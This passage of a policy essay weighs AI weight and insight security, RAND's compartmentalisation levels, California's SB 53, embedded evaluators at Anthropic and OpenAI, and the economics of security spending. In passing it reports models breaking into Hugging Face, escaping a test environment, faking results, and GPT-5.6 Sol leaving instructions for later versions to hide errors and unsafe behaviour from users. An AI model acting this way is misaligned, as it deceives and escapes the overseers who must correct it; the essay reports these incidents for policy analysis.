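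Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and wants credit for its caution. But their account has some outside support. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI noted a sharp rise in disclosures of software flaws after Mythos appeared, and took it as a sign that AI was finding flaws at scale.

Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix, and publishing the fix can help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises an October test in which GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six versions of the browser. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. A five-month head start is therefore worth a lot to a browser maker that updates its users automatically, but much less to a hospital with old equipment that is hard to update.

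Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI makes a similar point about open models, arguing that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He was disagreeing with Hugging Face's Clem Delangue, who believes that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. If Papadatos is right, hospitals need as much warning as possible, and a theft would take away the months that a closed release was supposed to give them. In the example, the thief has the model running a month before its launch, when outside defenders may not have seen it.

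A delay of a few months matters less in biology, where a defence may take years to develop. Guarding the weights would still shorten the period of danger, but people would not have time to put a defence in place unless every capable developer also decided not to publish such a model.

### Time to make money

The same few months' lead is worth a great deal to the developer. AISI calculated that one of its long hacking tests cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so customers have a strong reason to switch once an open model is good enough for their task. Tom's Hardware, citing the Linux Foundation, reports that closed models still took 96 per cent of customer spending on the model marketplace OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Many customers were evidently willing to pay for models that were a few months ahead.

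The lag does protect developers' profits, as critics say, but it also benefits everyone else, just as a bank's vault protects both the bank and its customers. How a developer uses the time is a better test of whether its head start serves the public. Anthropic gave up some sales when it restricted Mythos Preview, and defenders used the model to find flaws. A developer that immediately sells a dangerous model to everyone, without helping defenders prepare, has a weaker claim to be serving the public. Even then, guarding the weights helps, because some of its customers are defenders and a thief could use the model without its filters and monitoring.

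The case for guarding a model's weights also weakens steadily after launch, as open models catch up. Once they match the model in every dangerous ability, strict protection mostly benefits its owner, and the public has little reason to demand it. The developer's security staff would then do more good by protecting the next model.

### Evidence that could narrow the dispute

Testers could measure the lag separately for each dangerous ability, using private tasks that developers can't train for, and report how long open models take to match a particular closed one. AISI's work on hacking is close to this, but comparable figures for biology are scarcer. Closed developers could also tell a regulator when a model first reached a given level internally, which would replace the example's guess of two months with an actual figure.

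The value of preparation time depends on how many serious flaws defenders patch, and how many users install the patches, before an open model can find the same flaws. Software makers already have much of this data. The release of GLM-5.3 also provides a rough natural experiment. If successful attacks rise sharply in the following months, mostly against unpatched systems, the delay was protecting people. If attacks barely change, either defenders used their time well or the danger was smaller than Anthropic claimed, and the patching data would help determine which.

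## Whether internal knowledge can be kept secret without harming science and oversight

Open developers can catch up partly by learning how closed developers built their models, so a company that guards its weights perfectly could still lose much of its lead through conversations. A duty to guard algorithmic insights as well might lengthen that lead, but it would also restrict what staff can tell colleagues, other scientists and the outsiders who check whether the company is being careful. Those outsiders often need some of the same information that would help a rival.

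### Why insights escape

Limits on outgoing data are one of the best defences for weights, but they give almost no protection to insights such as training methods. At 400 kilobytes an hour, stealing a 2-terabyte model would take centuries, while a one-page description of a training method (about 3 kilobytes) would get out in 27 seconds. Someone who knows the method could also reveal it in conversation. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for their July 2026 RAND study of insights, that an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call.

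Ideas are hard to protect when they are small or when many people need them for their work. Researchers who find a new method cannot keep it to themselves, because engineers and IT staff have to apply it. The method may exist in code, in an internal document and in several people's memories, and a thief needs only one of these. Outsiders can also work out some insights from the finished product. Once a company sells a model that reasons at length before it answers, rivals know that the approach works, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. RAND found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend.

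RAND held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 to work out what protecting this knowledge would require. Twenty experts took part, half of them remotely and on their own schedule. They judged which methods of attack were feasible for each of the five classes of attacker in RAND's earlier study of weights, and how well various defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of judgements to find levels of protection that were too weak or too strict. They also interviewed eight experts and later asked for corrections to the draft. Most participants came from security, and RAND lists only one expert in AI research and one in AI safety, so the panel knew more about theft than about how secrecy would harm a laboratory's work.

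The study lists 44 methods of attack in the same nine categories as for weights. Thirty-eight carry over from the earlier study, and six are new:

- drawing secrets out of staff in conversation
- exploiting former employees
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives secrets away

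The experts worried most about people. An employee may innocently give away a method in a conference talk, and no software can prevent that. They also thought that even amateurs could succeed with several kinds of attack, such as tricking staff or using exposed passwords, because these rely on the company's mistakes more than on the attacker's skill. A newer problem is that an AI coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may show engineers secrets from projects they have no permission to see.

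### What five levels of secrecy would do to a laboratory

RAND's insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, match the five classes of attacker, and each level adds measures to those of the level below. The table lists some of the measures that would affect researchers most.

| Level | Hiring and staff | Working together | Contact with outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Little change | Monitoring software on important computers | Little change |
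| ISL2 | Security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it | No sensitive insights over insecure channels |
| ISL3 | Screening of new staff, spot checks, software that looks for unusual behaviour | Formal compartments with membership lists and code names | Separate confidentiality agreements for each compartment |
| ISL4 | Staff report certain relationships and take compulsory holidays | Remote work only from approved places, two people present for the most sensitive insights | Company reviews publications and social media, strict rules on foreign travel |
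| ISL5 | Government-style vetting, living quarters on site | Nobody belongs to two of the most secret compartments, no remote work | Insights never leave approved places |

Many companies probably already meet most of the requirements of ISL1 and ISL2. ISL3 would start to hinder researchers, although defence contractors cope with similar rules. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how a laboratory works and might need government help. At ISL4, for example, a company would plant false information to trace leaks. Bankers might tolerate this more easily than scientists, who could waste months on a false result. The company would also have to tell an inspector which documents were fake.

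The most important measure is compartmentalisation, which means staff see only what they need for their work. It begins as an informal habit at ISL2 and becomes a formal system at ISL3. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, so even a spy on the staff can reach only one area of research.

Its price is that honest colleagues can't reach the other areas either. Suppose a company divides 1,000 researchers into ten equal compartments. A spy in one of them sees about a tenth of the secrets. Before the division, the number of pairs of researchers who could discuss everything was:

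1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500.

Afterwards it is:

10 × (100 × 99 ÷ 2) = 49,500.

The number of possible conversations has also fallen to about a tenth. A sensible company would reduce the loss by putting people who already work together in the same compartment, but it can't predict which conversation will produce the next good idea. A team may also repeat an experiment that has already failed in another compartment, since a company might want to protect its knowledge of what does not work.

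Researchers trained in universities may find this secrecy particularly hard to accept. In Merton's account, scientists share their findings in return for recognition, but a researcher in a secret compartment may not get recognition even from most of her own colleagues. She can also move to a rival with looser rules, taking what she knows with her. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about the highest levels of security, mainly over whether the benefits justified the costs for a particular company. Neither side generally disputed that security was needed or that strong security was expensive.

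Restricting information to separate teams can also hide dangers. One team may know that it rewarded a model for finishing tasks quickly, while another notices the model faking its results. If neither can see the other's work, the company may take much longer to connect the faking to the reward.

RAND suggests that a company might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights only at the second. That is a sensible default, because most insights are useless to a criminal who can't train a large model. The main exceptions are inexpensive techniques for improving a finished model, such as further training or better prompting. A small group could apply these to a model that anyone can download, so the most dangerous of them may deserve the third level (ISL3).

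### What a copier wants and what an overseer needs

Secrecy and oversight conflict much more over some kinds of information than others. A training recipe specifies how a company cleans its data and the order and settings it uses to train a model. It is mostly useful to rivals who want to copy the company's methods, and they could use it for every later model. Overseers can usually learn more about a model's dangers by testing the finished model than by reading the recipe. They may still need the part that describes what the model was rewarded for, because bad rewards can teach it to cheat.

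An incident report describes what a model did, how long the company took to notice, and what the company changed afterwards. This information mostly helps overseers, and a rival would learn little from it about building a better model. A company may need to delay details of a flaw it has not yet repaired, but the rest of the report is not a trade secret merely because the company may find it embarrassing.

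A safety evaluation that includes its methods helps both science and oversight. If a company reports that its model could not help a beginner make a dangerous virus, the result means little unless readers know how hard the testers tried, including whether they removed the model's refusals, what tools they gave it and how they phrased their questions. But techniques for drawing out a model's full ability are insights by RAND's definition, and a criminal could use them too. A company can publish the result and a general account of the method, and share the working details with someone who has promised to keep them confidential.

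### What California lets companies hide and employees report

California's SB 53 lets a company redact the safety documents it must publish where this is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe what sort of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full text for five years. Nobody outside the company has to approve a redaction beforehand, but an investigator could later check whether the reason was genuine.

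The law also protects some whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not use a contract to prevent an employee from reporting, or punish her for reporting, what she reasonably believes is a breach of this law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. She can report it to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with the authority to deal with it. Large developers must also provide a way to report anonymously inside the company.

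This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else would have to rely on other laws, and so would anyone who went to a newspaper. The protection is also less useful in a company that strictly compartmentalizes information, because employees can report only what they have seen.

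A dispute at OpenAI in 2024 showed why employees might need such a law. The company's exit terms included non-disparagement clauses, which forbade departing staff to criticise it. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said the company had removed these clauses in May 2024, along with terms that let it cancel stock options it had already granted. He wanted employees to be able to "raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so".

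Non-disparagement clauses do little for security. A confidentiality agreement can protect a training recipe, but an employee who says her employer rushed its safety tests reveals no method that a rival could use. A duty to protect insights would therefore not justify such clauses. RAND's list even includes whistleblower protection among the measures against insider threats at ISL2, and an employee who can safely report a danger has less reason to take documents home.

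### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The evaluators would check that Anthropic kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both how it trained its models and the finished models themselves. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI.

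Trade secrets quickly became an obstacle in the talks on independent reviews. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control on 5 October over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone placed at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

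Ten days later Anthropic announced fairly generous terms for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and investigates incidents. Six METR employees received company computers, desks, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction, as long as it does not reveal what the company removed.

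Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withheld the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six evaluators have found. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing part of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

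Under OpenAI's narrower terms, announced on 16 November, four organisations would assess particular questions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of "deep access", including to source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo Research, one of the four, will place six people in OpenAI for four months to study whether models might secretly work against their developers. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo to protect intellectual property or security, or because sharing it is technically infeasible, but not because it is unfavourable.

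The stricter limits are on contact with people. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest others. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. She thinks employees are valuable because they reveal what an assessor has failed to ask about.

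Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and concludes that OpenAI did not keep Altman's promise, although he welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen access over time.

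Some of these limits have a good reason. Internal messages mix safety concerns with customers' business, legal advice and the insights rivals most want, and RAND thinks they are among the hardest places to contain insights. But Anthropic faces the same problem and still encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to a colleague who works on risk. Intellectual property can justify strict rules about what evaluators take away and whom they work for next. It is a much weaker reason to restrict which employees they may meet, because a company that already trusts a large staff with its secrets adds little risk by trusting six more people under binding agreements.

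### Whether companies publish less than they did

The clearest change is in what companies publish about how they build models. Google published the transformer in 2017, OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret in 2023, and by 2026 Anthropic was withholding its models' architecture even from evaluators in its offices. Clubic reports that Anthropic also treats details of training and computing power as commercial secrets. These examples fit a move towards secrecy about methods, but they come from a few companies and do not show how much the industry publishes overall.

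Companies are more willing to publish safety research. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. The tests covered false statements, attempts to bypass safeguards, and scheming. OpenAI has also published unflattering findings about itself. According to UA.News, the company disclosed that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for later versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

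Companies have more reason to publish safety techniques than training recipes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that other companies can adopt published safety techniques, which makes every company's models less dangerous. He adds that a reputation for good practices helps Anthropic recruit, and that rivals copy those practices to compete for the same people. A company that publishes a training recipe also helps its rivals, but gets much less in return. However, companies choose which safety findings to publish, and those may be the least damaging ones.

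Safety research is also hard to separate from other research. The 2017 method of training models on human preferences, for example, came from research on making AI do what people want and later made chatbots profitable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that anyone who had obtained the method early could have improved every later model they trained. A strict duty to guard valuable insights might have kept it secret, and other developers would then have lacked one of their main tools for controlling how models behave.

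### Secrecy as an excuse

Critics of a duty to protect information fear that companies would use the duty to hide their mistakes. A company can call almost anything about its models a trade secret, and outsiders can't test the claim without seeing the secret. Under a broad legal duty, a company could also say that the law required it to withhold information, whereas now it has to defend withholding as its own decision.

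The events of 2026 give the critics some support. Both companies had publicly endorsed independent publication, but Reuters reported that they later sought strict control over it in private. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that evaluators may need information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet, but if it is right, the public had heard about only a small part of the problem.

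A company can also influence evaluators without a formal veto, because they depend on it for access. METR and the research group Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI. They had planned two days at the company but needed six, spread over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They stood by their conclusions and praised the access they eventually got. But according to The Indian Express, they also said they had drafted and redacted the report with the worry that developers might not invite outsiders in after the next serious incident.

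Financial ties can also weaken independent oversight. Anthropic's first announced evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. Evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate.

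The best reply to the critics is that a company can show information to an evaluator or regulator in confidence. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered its written questions and let it interview important employees. METR tried to mark where its conclusions relied on this private evidence. Readers could not check the evidence, but they knew someone outside the company had seen it.

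Confidential access can improve security as well as oversight. In 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, early access to its ChatGPT Agent, which helped the testers understand how the system was built. They later found two flaws that in some circumstances would have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that their full attack worked about half the time.

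Sharing secrets with outside evaluators also adds people who might leak them. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds secrets from several AI companies is an attractive target. Evaluators should therefore meet the same security standards as the company staff they work with. Working on the company's own computers, as METR does at Anthropic, reduces this risk.

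Confidential disclosure works only if the company does not make the final decision about what stays confidential. Anthropic's agreement with METR partly meets this condition by fixing the categories of confidential information in advance and letting METR object in public. A regulator or judge with access to the full text could go further by settling the disagreement. Courts already do this in trade secret cases, where a judge can read documents that the public can't. In his November essay, Amodei included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, which would at least mean that evaluators' access was no longer voluntary for companies.

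Lawmakers who want to require companies to protect insights can reduce the danger of concealment by defining the duty narrowly. It should cover specific methods that would help someone build or misuse a dangerous model, and exclude incidents, test results and employees' concerns. The law should also state that showing protected information to an authorised evaluator, regulator or court never breaches the duty. A broad duty to protect "sensitive" knowledge would give companies the excuse for concealment that critics fear, and would do little to prevent leaks through conversation, which is how insights usually get out.

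### Evidence that would help

METR is assessing Anthropic and OpenAI on different terms. It has broad access to Anthropic's systems and staff, while its first assessment of OpenAI concentrates on one large training run. If METR recorded which of its important findings at Anthropic came from unplanned conversations or internal messages, readers could estimate what an assessor without those sources would miss. The comparison would be rough because the two companies have different problems, but it would be better than relying on either company's assurances.

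An independent expert could test the charge of concealment by reading a sample of safety documents in full and judging how many of the redacted passages would have helped a copier or an attacker. SB 53 requires companies to keep the unredacted material for five years, so it would be available for such an audit. Critics would have less reason to worry if nearly all the redactions protected real secrets. If many of them mostly protected the company from embarrassment, California could start requiring someone outside the company to approve redactions.

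The harm to science is harder to measure. Researchers could count how many of the papers each large company has published each year since 2017 gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat the results, with safety papers counted separately. A company that compartmentalized information in some teams before others could compare how often each team repeated failed experiments, how quickly it noticed faults in its models, and how many people left.

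## Whether commercial incentives produce enough security

A company that could lose billions of dollars if someone stole its best model has a good reason to guard it without being told to. Optimists conclude that a special duty is unnecessary. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.3 trillion in late November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and a good part of that value presumably depends on models nobody else can run.

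Competition for staff may also improve security, because rivals copy the responsible practices that attract recruits to Anthropic. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join Anthropic. He compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, but accepts that commercial competition also pushes companies to be less careful.

Pessimists reply that a company counts only its own losses from a theft. Because much of the harm falls on others, the amount a company rationally spends on security can still be too little for society. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, makes this argument about hacking in general.

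### What a theft is worth preventing

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built a simple model of how much a company should spend to protect information. It uses four quantities:

- v, the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra
- L, the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks
- z, the extra spending on security
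- S(z, v), the chance that an attack succeeds after that spending

Without extra spending, the company expects to lose vL. Spending z reduces this to S(z, v)L, so the net benefit is:

[v − S(z, v)]L − z.

The company should keep spending until the last dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. In one version of the model, S = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. Each extra dollar then helps less than the one before, and the best amount to spend is:

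z = (√(vαL) − 1)/α.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose someone is certain to attack a developer's weights and has a 20 per cent chance of success, so v = 0.2. Suppose also that α is 1 per $10 million, which means that the first $10 million of spending halves that chance. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion, or 100 units of $10 million, it should spend:

√(0.2 × 100) − 1 ≈ 3.47 units, or about $35 million.

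Now suppose criminals would use the stolen model to do another $9 billion of damage to other people. Counting everyone's losses, the best amount is:

√(0.2 × 1,000) − 1 ≈ 13.14 units, or about $131 million.

The gap of about $97 million comes from the externality. Spending that much more would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $31 million, so a company that cared only about profit would not do it. But it would reduce everyone's expected losses by about $306 million.

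Optimists can object that $1 billion is far too low. If news of a theft cut the value of a $1.3 trillion company by 1 per cent, its shareholders would lose $13 billion. The company would then have reason to spend more than $131 million to protect itself, and the harm to others would make less difference.

| Whose losses count | Loss from a theft | Best spending | Remaining chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
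| The developer's | $1 billion | $35 million | 4.5% |
| Everyone's | $10 billion | $131 million | 1.4% |
| The developer's, if its value falls by 1 per cent | $13 billion | $151 million | 1.2% |
| Everyone's, in that case | $22 billion | $200 million | 1.0% |

The answer therefore depends on how much a theft would hurt the developer, which varies with the thief. A theft that became public and helped a competitor might well cost the developer $13 billion, while one by a foreign agency that used its copy in secret might cost it almost nothing. With these numbers, a developer that expected to lose less than $50 million would spend nothing extra on security.

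Gordon and Loeb also found that, for two broad families of S, a company should never spend more than about 37 per cent of its expected loss on security. This limit depends on whose losses are counted, so when society's losses are included, the best spending can exceed 37 per cent of the company's own expected loss. In the example, the developer expects to lose $200 million without extra security, and the best spending for society is about two-thirds of that.

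### Where the model stops

Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for national assets or catastrophic losses. It assumes that a company cares only about average results, which they thought unrealistic for a very large loss, because most people would pay extra to avoid one. An AI model that might help someone start an epidemic is such a case, so $131 million is probably too low for it.

They also assume that a company can buy security in small amounts, each of which helps a little. This is reasonable for monitoring or staff training, but it fits the top of RAND's scale badly, because taking only half the measures needed to isolate a data centre may give no protection against the most capable states.

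In the second family of S that they studied, protecting something very easy to steal costs so much that the owner should give up. With their sample figures, a company with $400,000 at stake should spend nothing once an attack has more than about a 70 per cent chance of success. With $4 million at stake, spending is worthwhile until the chance reaches about 97 per cent. A developer might decide that it can't keep out the best state hackers and stop trying, even though the public has more to lose and would want it to continue.

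The model covers a single moment, so it ignores the advantage of being first. For a leading developer, that advantage may matter more than the price of guards and hardware. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, about a thousand times the larger sum in the example. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $7.7 billion every six weeks. If a delay caused by a security measure cost it 1 per cent of six weeks' revenue, it would lose about $77 million, more than twice the spending justified in the example.

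Weights also lose their value within months as better models appear, so a secure building that takes years to plan is a good investment only if the company counts all the later models it will protect. Managers trying to launch the current model may not think that far ahead.

Developers have a stronger motive to stop rivals from copying their models than to stop states from stealing them. A rival that distils a model can sell a cheaper one to the same customers, whereas a spy agency does not compete for them. A company guided by profit would therefore work hard to detect accounts that send suspiciously many queries. This would not stop an employee from leaving with the model on a disk, or a foreign state from planting a backdoor for use in wartime.

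Customers can't easily correct this by choosing the safest developer, because they can't see how well each one guards its weights. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a paper on the Bank of Canada's website, models companies that protect their clients as well as themselves. In the model, companies may signal their security spending to attract clients, but they still spend too little. The problem should be worse for AI weights, because many of the people stolen weights could harm aren't the developer's customers.

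### Years of warnings at OpenAI

Gordon and Loeb also left out conflicts between a company's senior managers and its head of security. In November 2026, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express described a broader version of this conflict at OpenAI. Five people familiar with the matter said that some employees had begun to raise concerns about security before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The employees took these concerns to the company's leaders and board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

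Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo in 2023 titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He feared that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, and he shared the memo with some board members after that year's break-in.

Another complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged spies, but AI agents can now search it for them. Three of the sources said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and the company did not always check the changes for weaknesses. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026, although this does not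 show that an unchecked change let them out.

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, thought competition was the cause of inadequate security. He wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from America's greatest adversaries.

OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in defending against insiders, criminals and states. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository does not contain the weights. It also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly, and it credited Dane Stuckey, who became its head of security in October 2024, for its strong approach.

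The sources were anonymous, and people who are unhappy with a company are more likely to talk to reporters. But their complaints were detailed, and OpenAI's answer is mostly about what it does now, so the complaints may have been right about earlier years. They concern the protection of insights and internal tools much more than the protection of weights. They also fit DePue's explanation better than a shortage of money, since restricting access to a repository takes up researchers' time but little money.

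OpenAI and Anthropic both still do much of their work on Slack, where intruders have found their staff discussing new models. thezvi suggests that nobody at either company has had time to work out something better.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic provided the best evidence for the optimists on 26 October 2026, when it filed an S-1, the document an American company uses to describe itself to investors before it first sells shares to the public. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the filing disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to improve its safeguards against theft of weights and other intellectual property. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

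On 30 November, Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if he was not satisfied by then. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes him as saying the delay was "primarily" to give the company time to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment.

Anthropic also moved staff away from work that makes its models better or cheaper to run. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that dozens had moved from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and that well over 100 more were to follow. These moves affect a few per cent of the company's employees, who numbered about 5,300 in September, but a larger share of its engineers. Anthropic also set up restricted computing clusters, replaced some outside software with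 its own, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Anthropic lost some progress by taking these steps, but less than six weeks' worth, because smaller research projects continued. Outsiders also can't confirm the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. Its author still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

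Investors did not seem alarmed by Amodei's announcement. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Some of that rise may have been unrelated to security, since Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day. If investors reward caution, commercial incentives do more for security than pessimists think, but one day's trading is poor evidence that investors do.

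It is also unclear whether the delay was a commercial decision. If Anthropic expected better protection to pay for itself, the delay supports the optimists' view that commercial incentives produce enough security. But Amodei may have accepted a loss because he thought it right. In that case he was acting on something like a duty, and a rival with the same commercial interests but fewer scruples would not have delayed. The warning in the S-1 fits this second explanation slightly better, though companies usually list every possible cost in such documents.

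A company selling shares has to tell investors in its S-1 what could reduce the value of those shares. Anthropic's filing lists states, hackers working for them, and insiders as possible thieves, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Spies might apply for jobs under false names, and outsiders might pressure employees to share secrets. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes passages about AI causing harm, most of which end by saying that this could hurt the company's business. The filing does warn of catastrophic risks to humanity, but its 93 pages of risks don't include an estimate of how much a stolen model might cost people other than the company and its investors.

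### Whether spending came before or after incidents

If commercial incentives were enough, companies would improve their security as their models became more valuable, without waiting for a break-in. The evidence that they do this is mixed.

| When | What the company did | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to March 2025 | Anthropic built up a security team and announced searches of its offices for hidden devices | No publicly known break-in at Anthropic |
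| October 2024 | OpenAI's current head of security joined | The press had reported the 2023 break-in that July |
| August 2026 | OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work | Its models had attacked Hugging Face, and Hacktron had broken in |
| By late October 2026 | Anthropic delayed pretraining | Several developers' models had broken into other organisations during tests |
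| November 2026 | OpenAI announced a new "security sprint" | It had found the recorder in its meeting room, and Reuters had asked for comment |

The earliest example is also the best evidence for the optimists, who think commercial incentives produce enough security. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported in March 2025 that Anthropic had already built up its security team. Investors then valued the company at $61.5 billion, about a twentieth of its later value. The searches for hidden devices that Anthropic announced look wise now that OpenAI has found a recorder in its executives' meeting room. OpenAI can fairly say that finding the device shows its own security programme working.

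Most of the larger changes came later, after incidents. According to one of Reuters' sources, the OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned the engineers in August, a month after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the incident showed the company had underestimated its models' ability to hack real systems, and that this made its security work more urgent.

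Amodei denies that an incident, or a credible fear of one, caused Anthropic's delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). That may be true, but the decision followed a summer in which Anthropic's models had got into other organisations' systems, so we can't tell from the timing whether the company acted out of foresight or in reaction to those events.

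A company that spends more on security after an incident may have learned that attacks are more likely to succeed than it thought, which is a reason to spend more in Gordon and Loeb's model. The increase doesn't necessarily mean the company was careless before. But companies learn this way only from incidents they notice. The attack on Hugging Face brought OpenAI bad publicity and official investigations. If a state copied OpenAI's weights undetected, neither would follow, and the company would have no new reason to improve its security.

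AI may also make security cheaper. Brockman asked an OpenAI model to examine his personal website, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. If AI made each dollar in the example buy four times as much protection, the developer's best spending would fall from $35 million to about $20 million, and the chance of theft would still halve, to 2.2 per cent. Commercial incentives would then produce more security for less money. But attackers have similar tools, which raise the chance of a successful attack at any level of spending. Anthropic's 18,000 fixes could mean that AI has made old flaws easier to find, or that the company had left known flaws alone because fixing them did not seem worthwhile. Knowing how many were already on a list would help distinguish between these explanations.

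### Weights that will soon be free

An open-weight developer has less to lose from a theft than a closed one. If it plans to publish a model in three weeks, a thief gets the weights only three weeks early, and the developer loses little revenue. In the example, a developer that expected to lose less than $50 million would spend nothing extra on security, and many open-weight developers may be in that position. Once they publish the weights, they have no commercial reason to keep them secret.

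For most open-weight models, theft before release adds little danger, because the weights are about to be free anyway. Open-weight developers also have a commercial reason to stop intruders from altering their files, since users would abandon a developer that distributed a backdoor. A company such as Moonshot, which also sells access to its models, has customers' data and its own service to protect.

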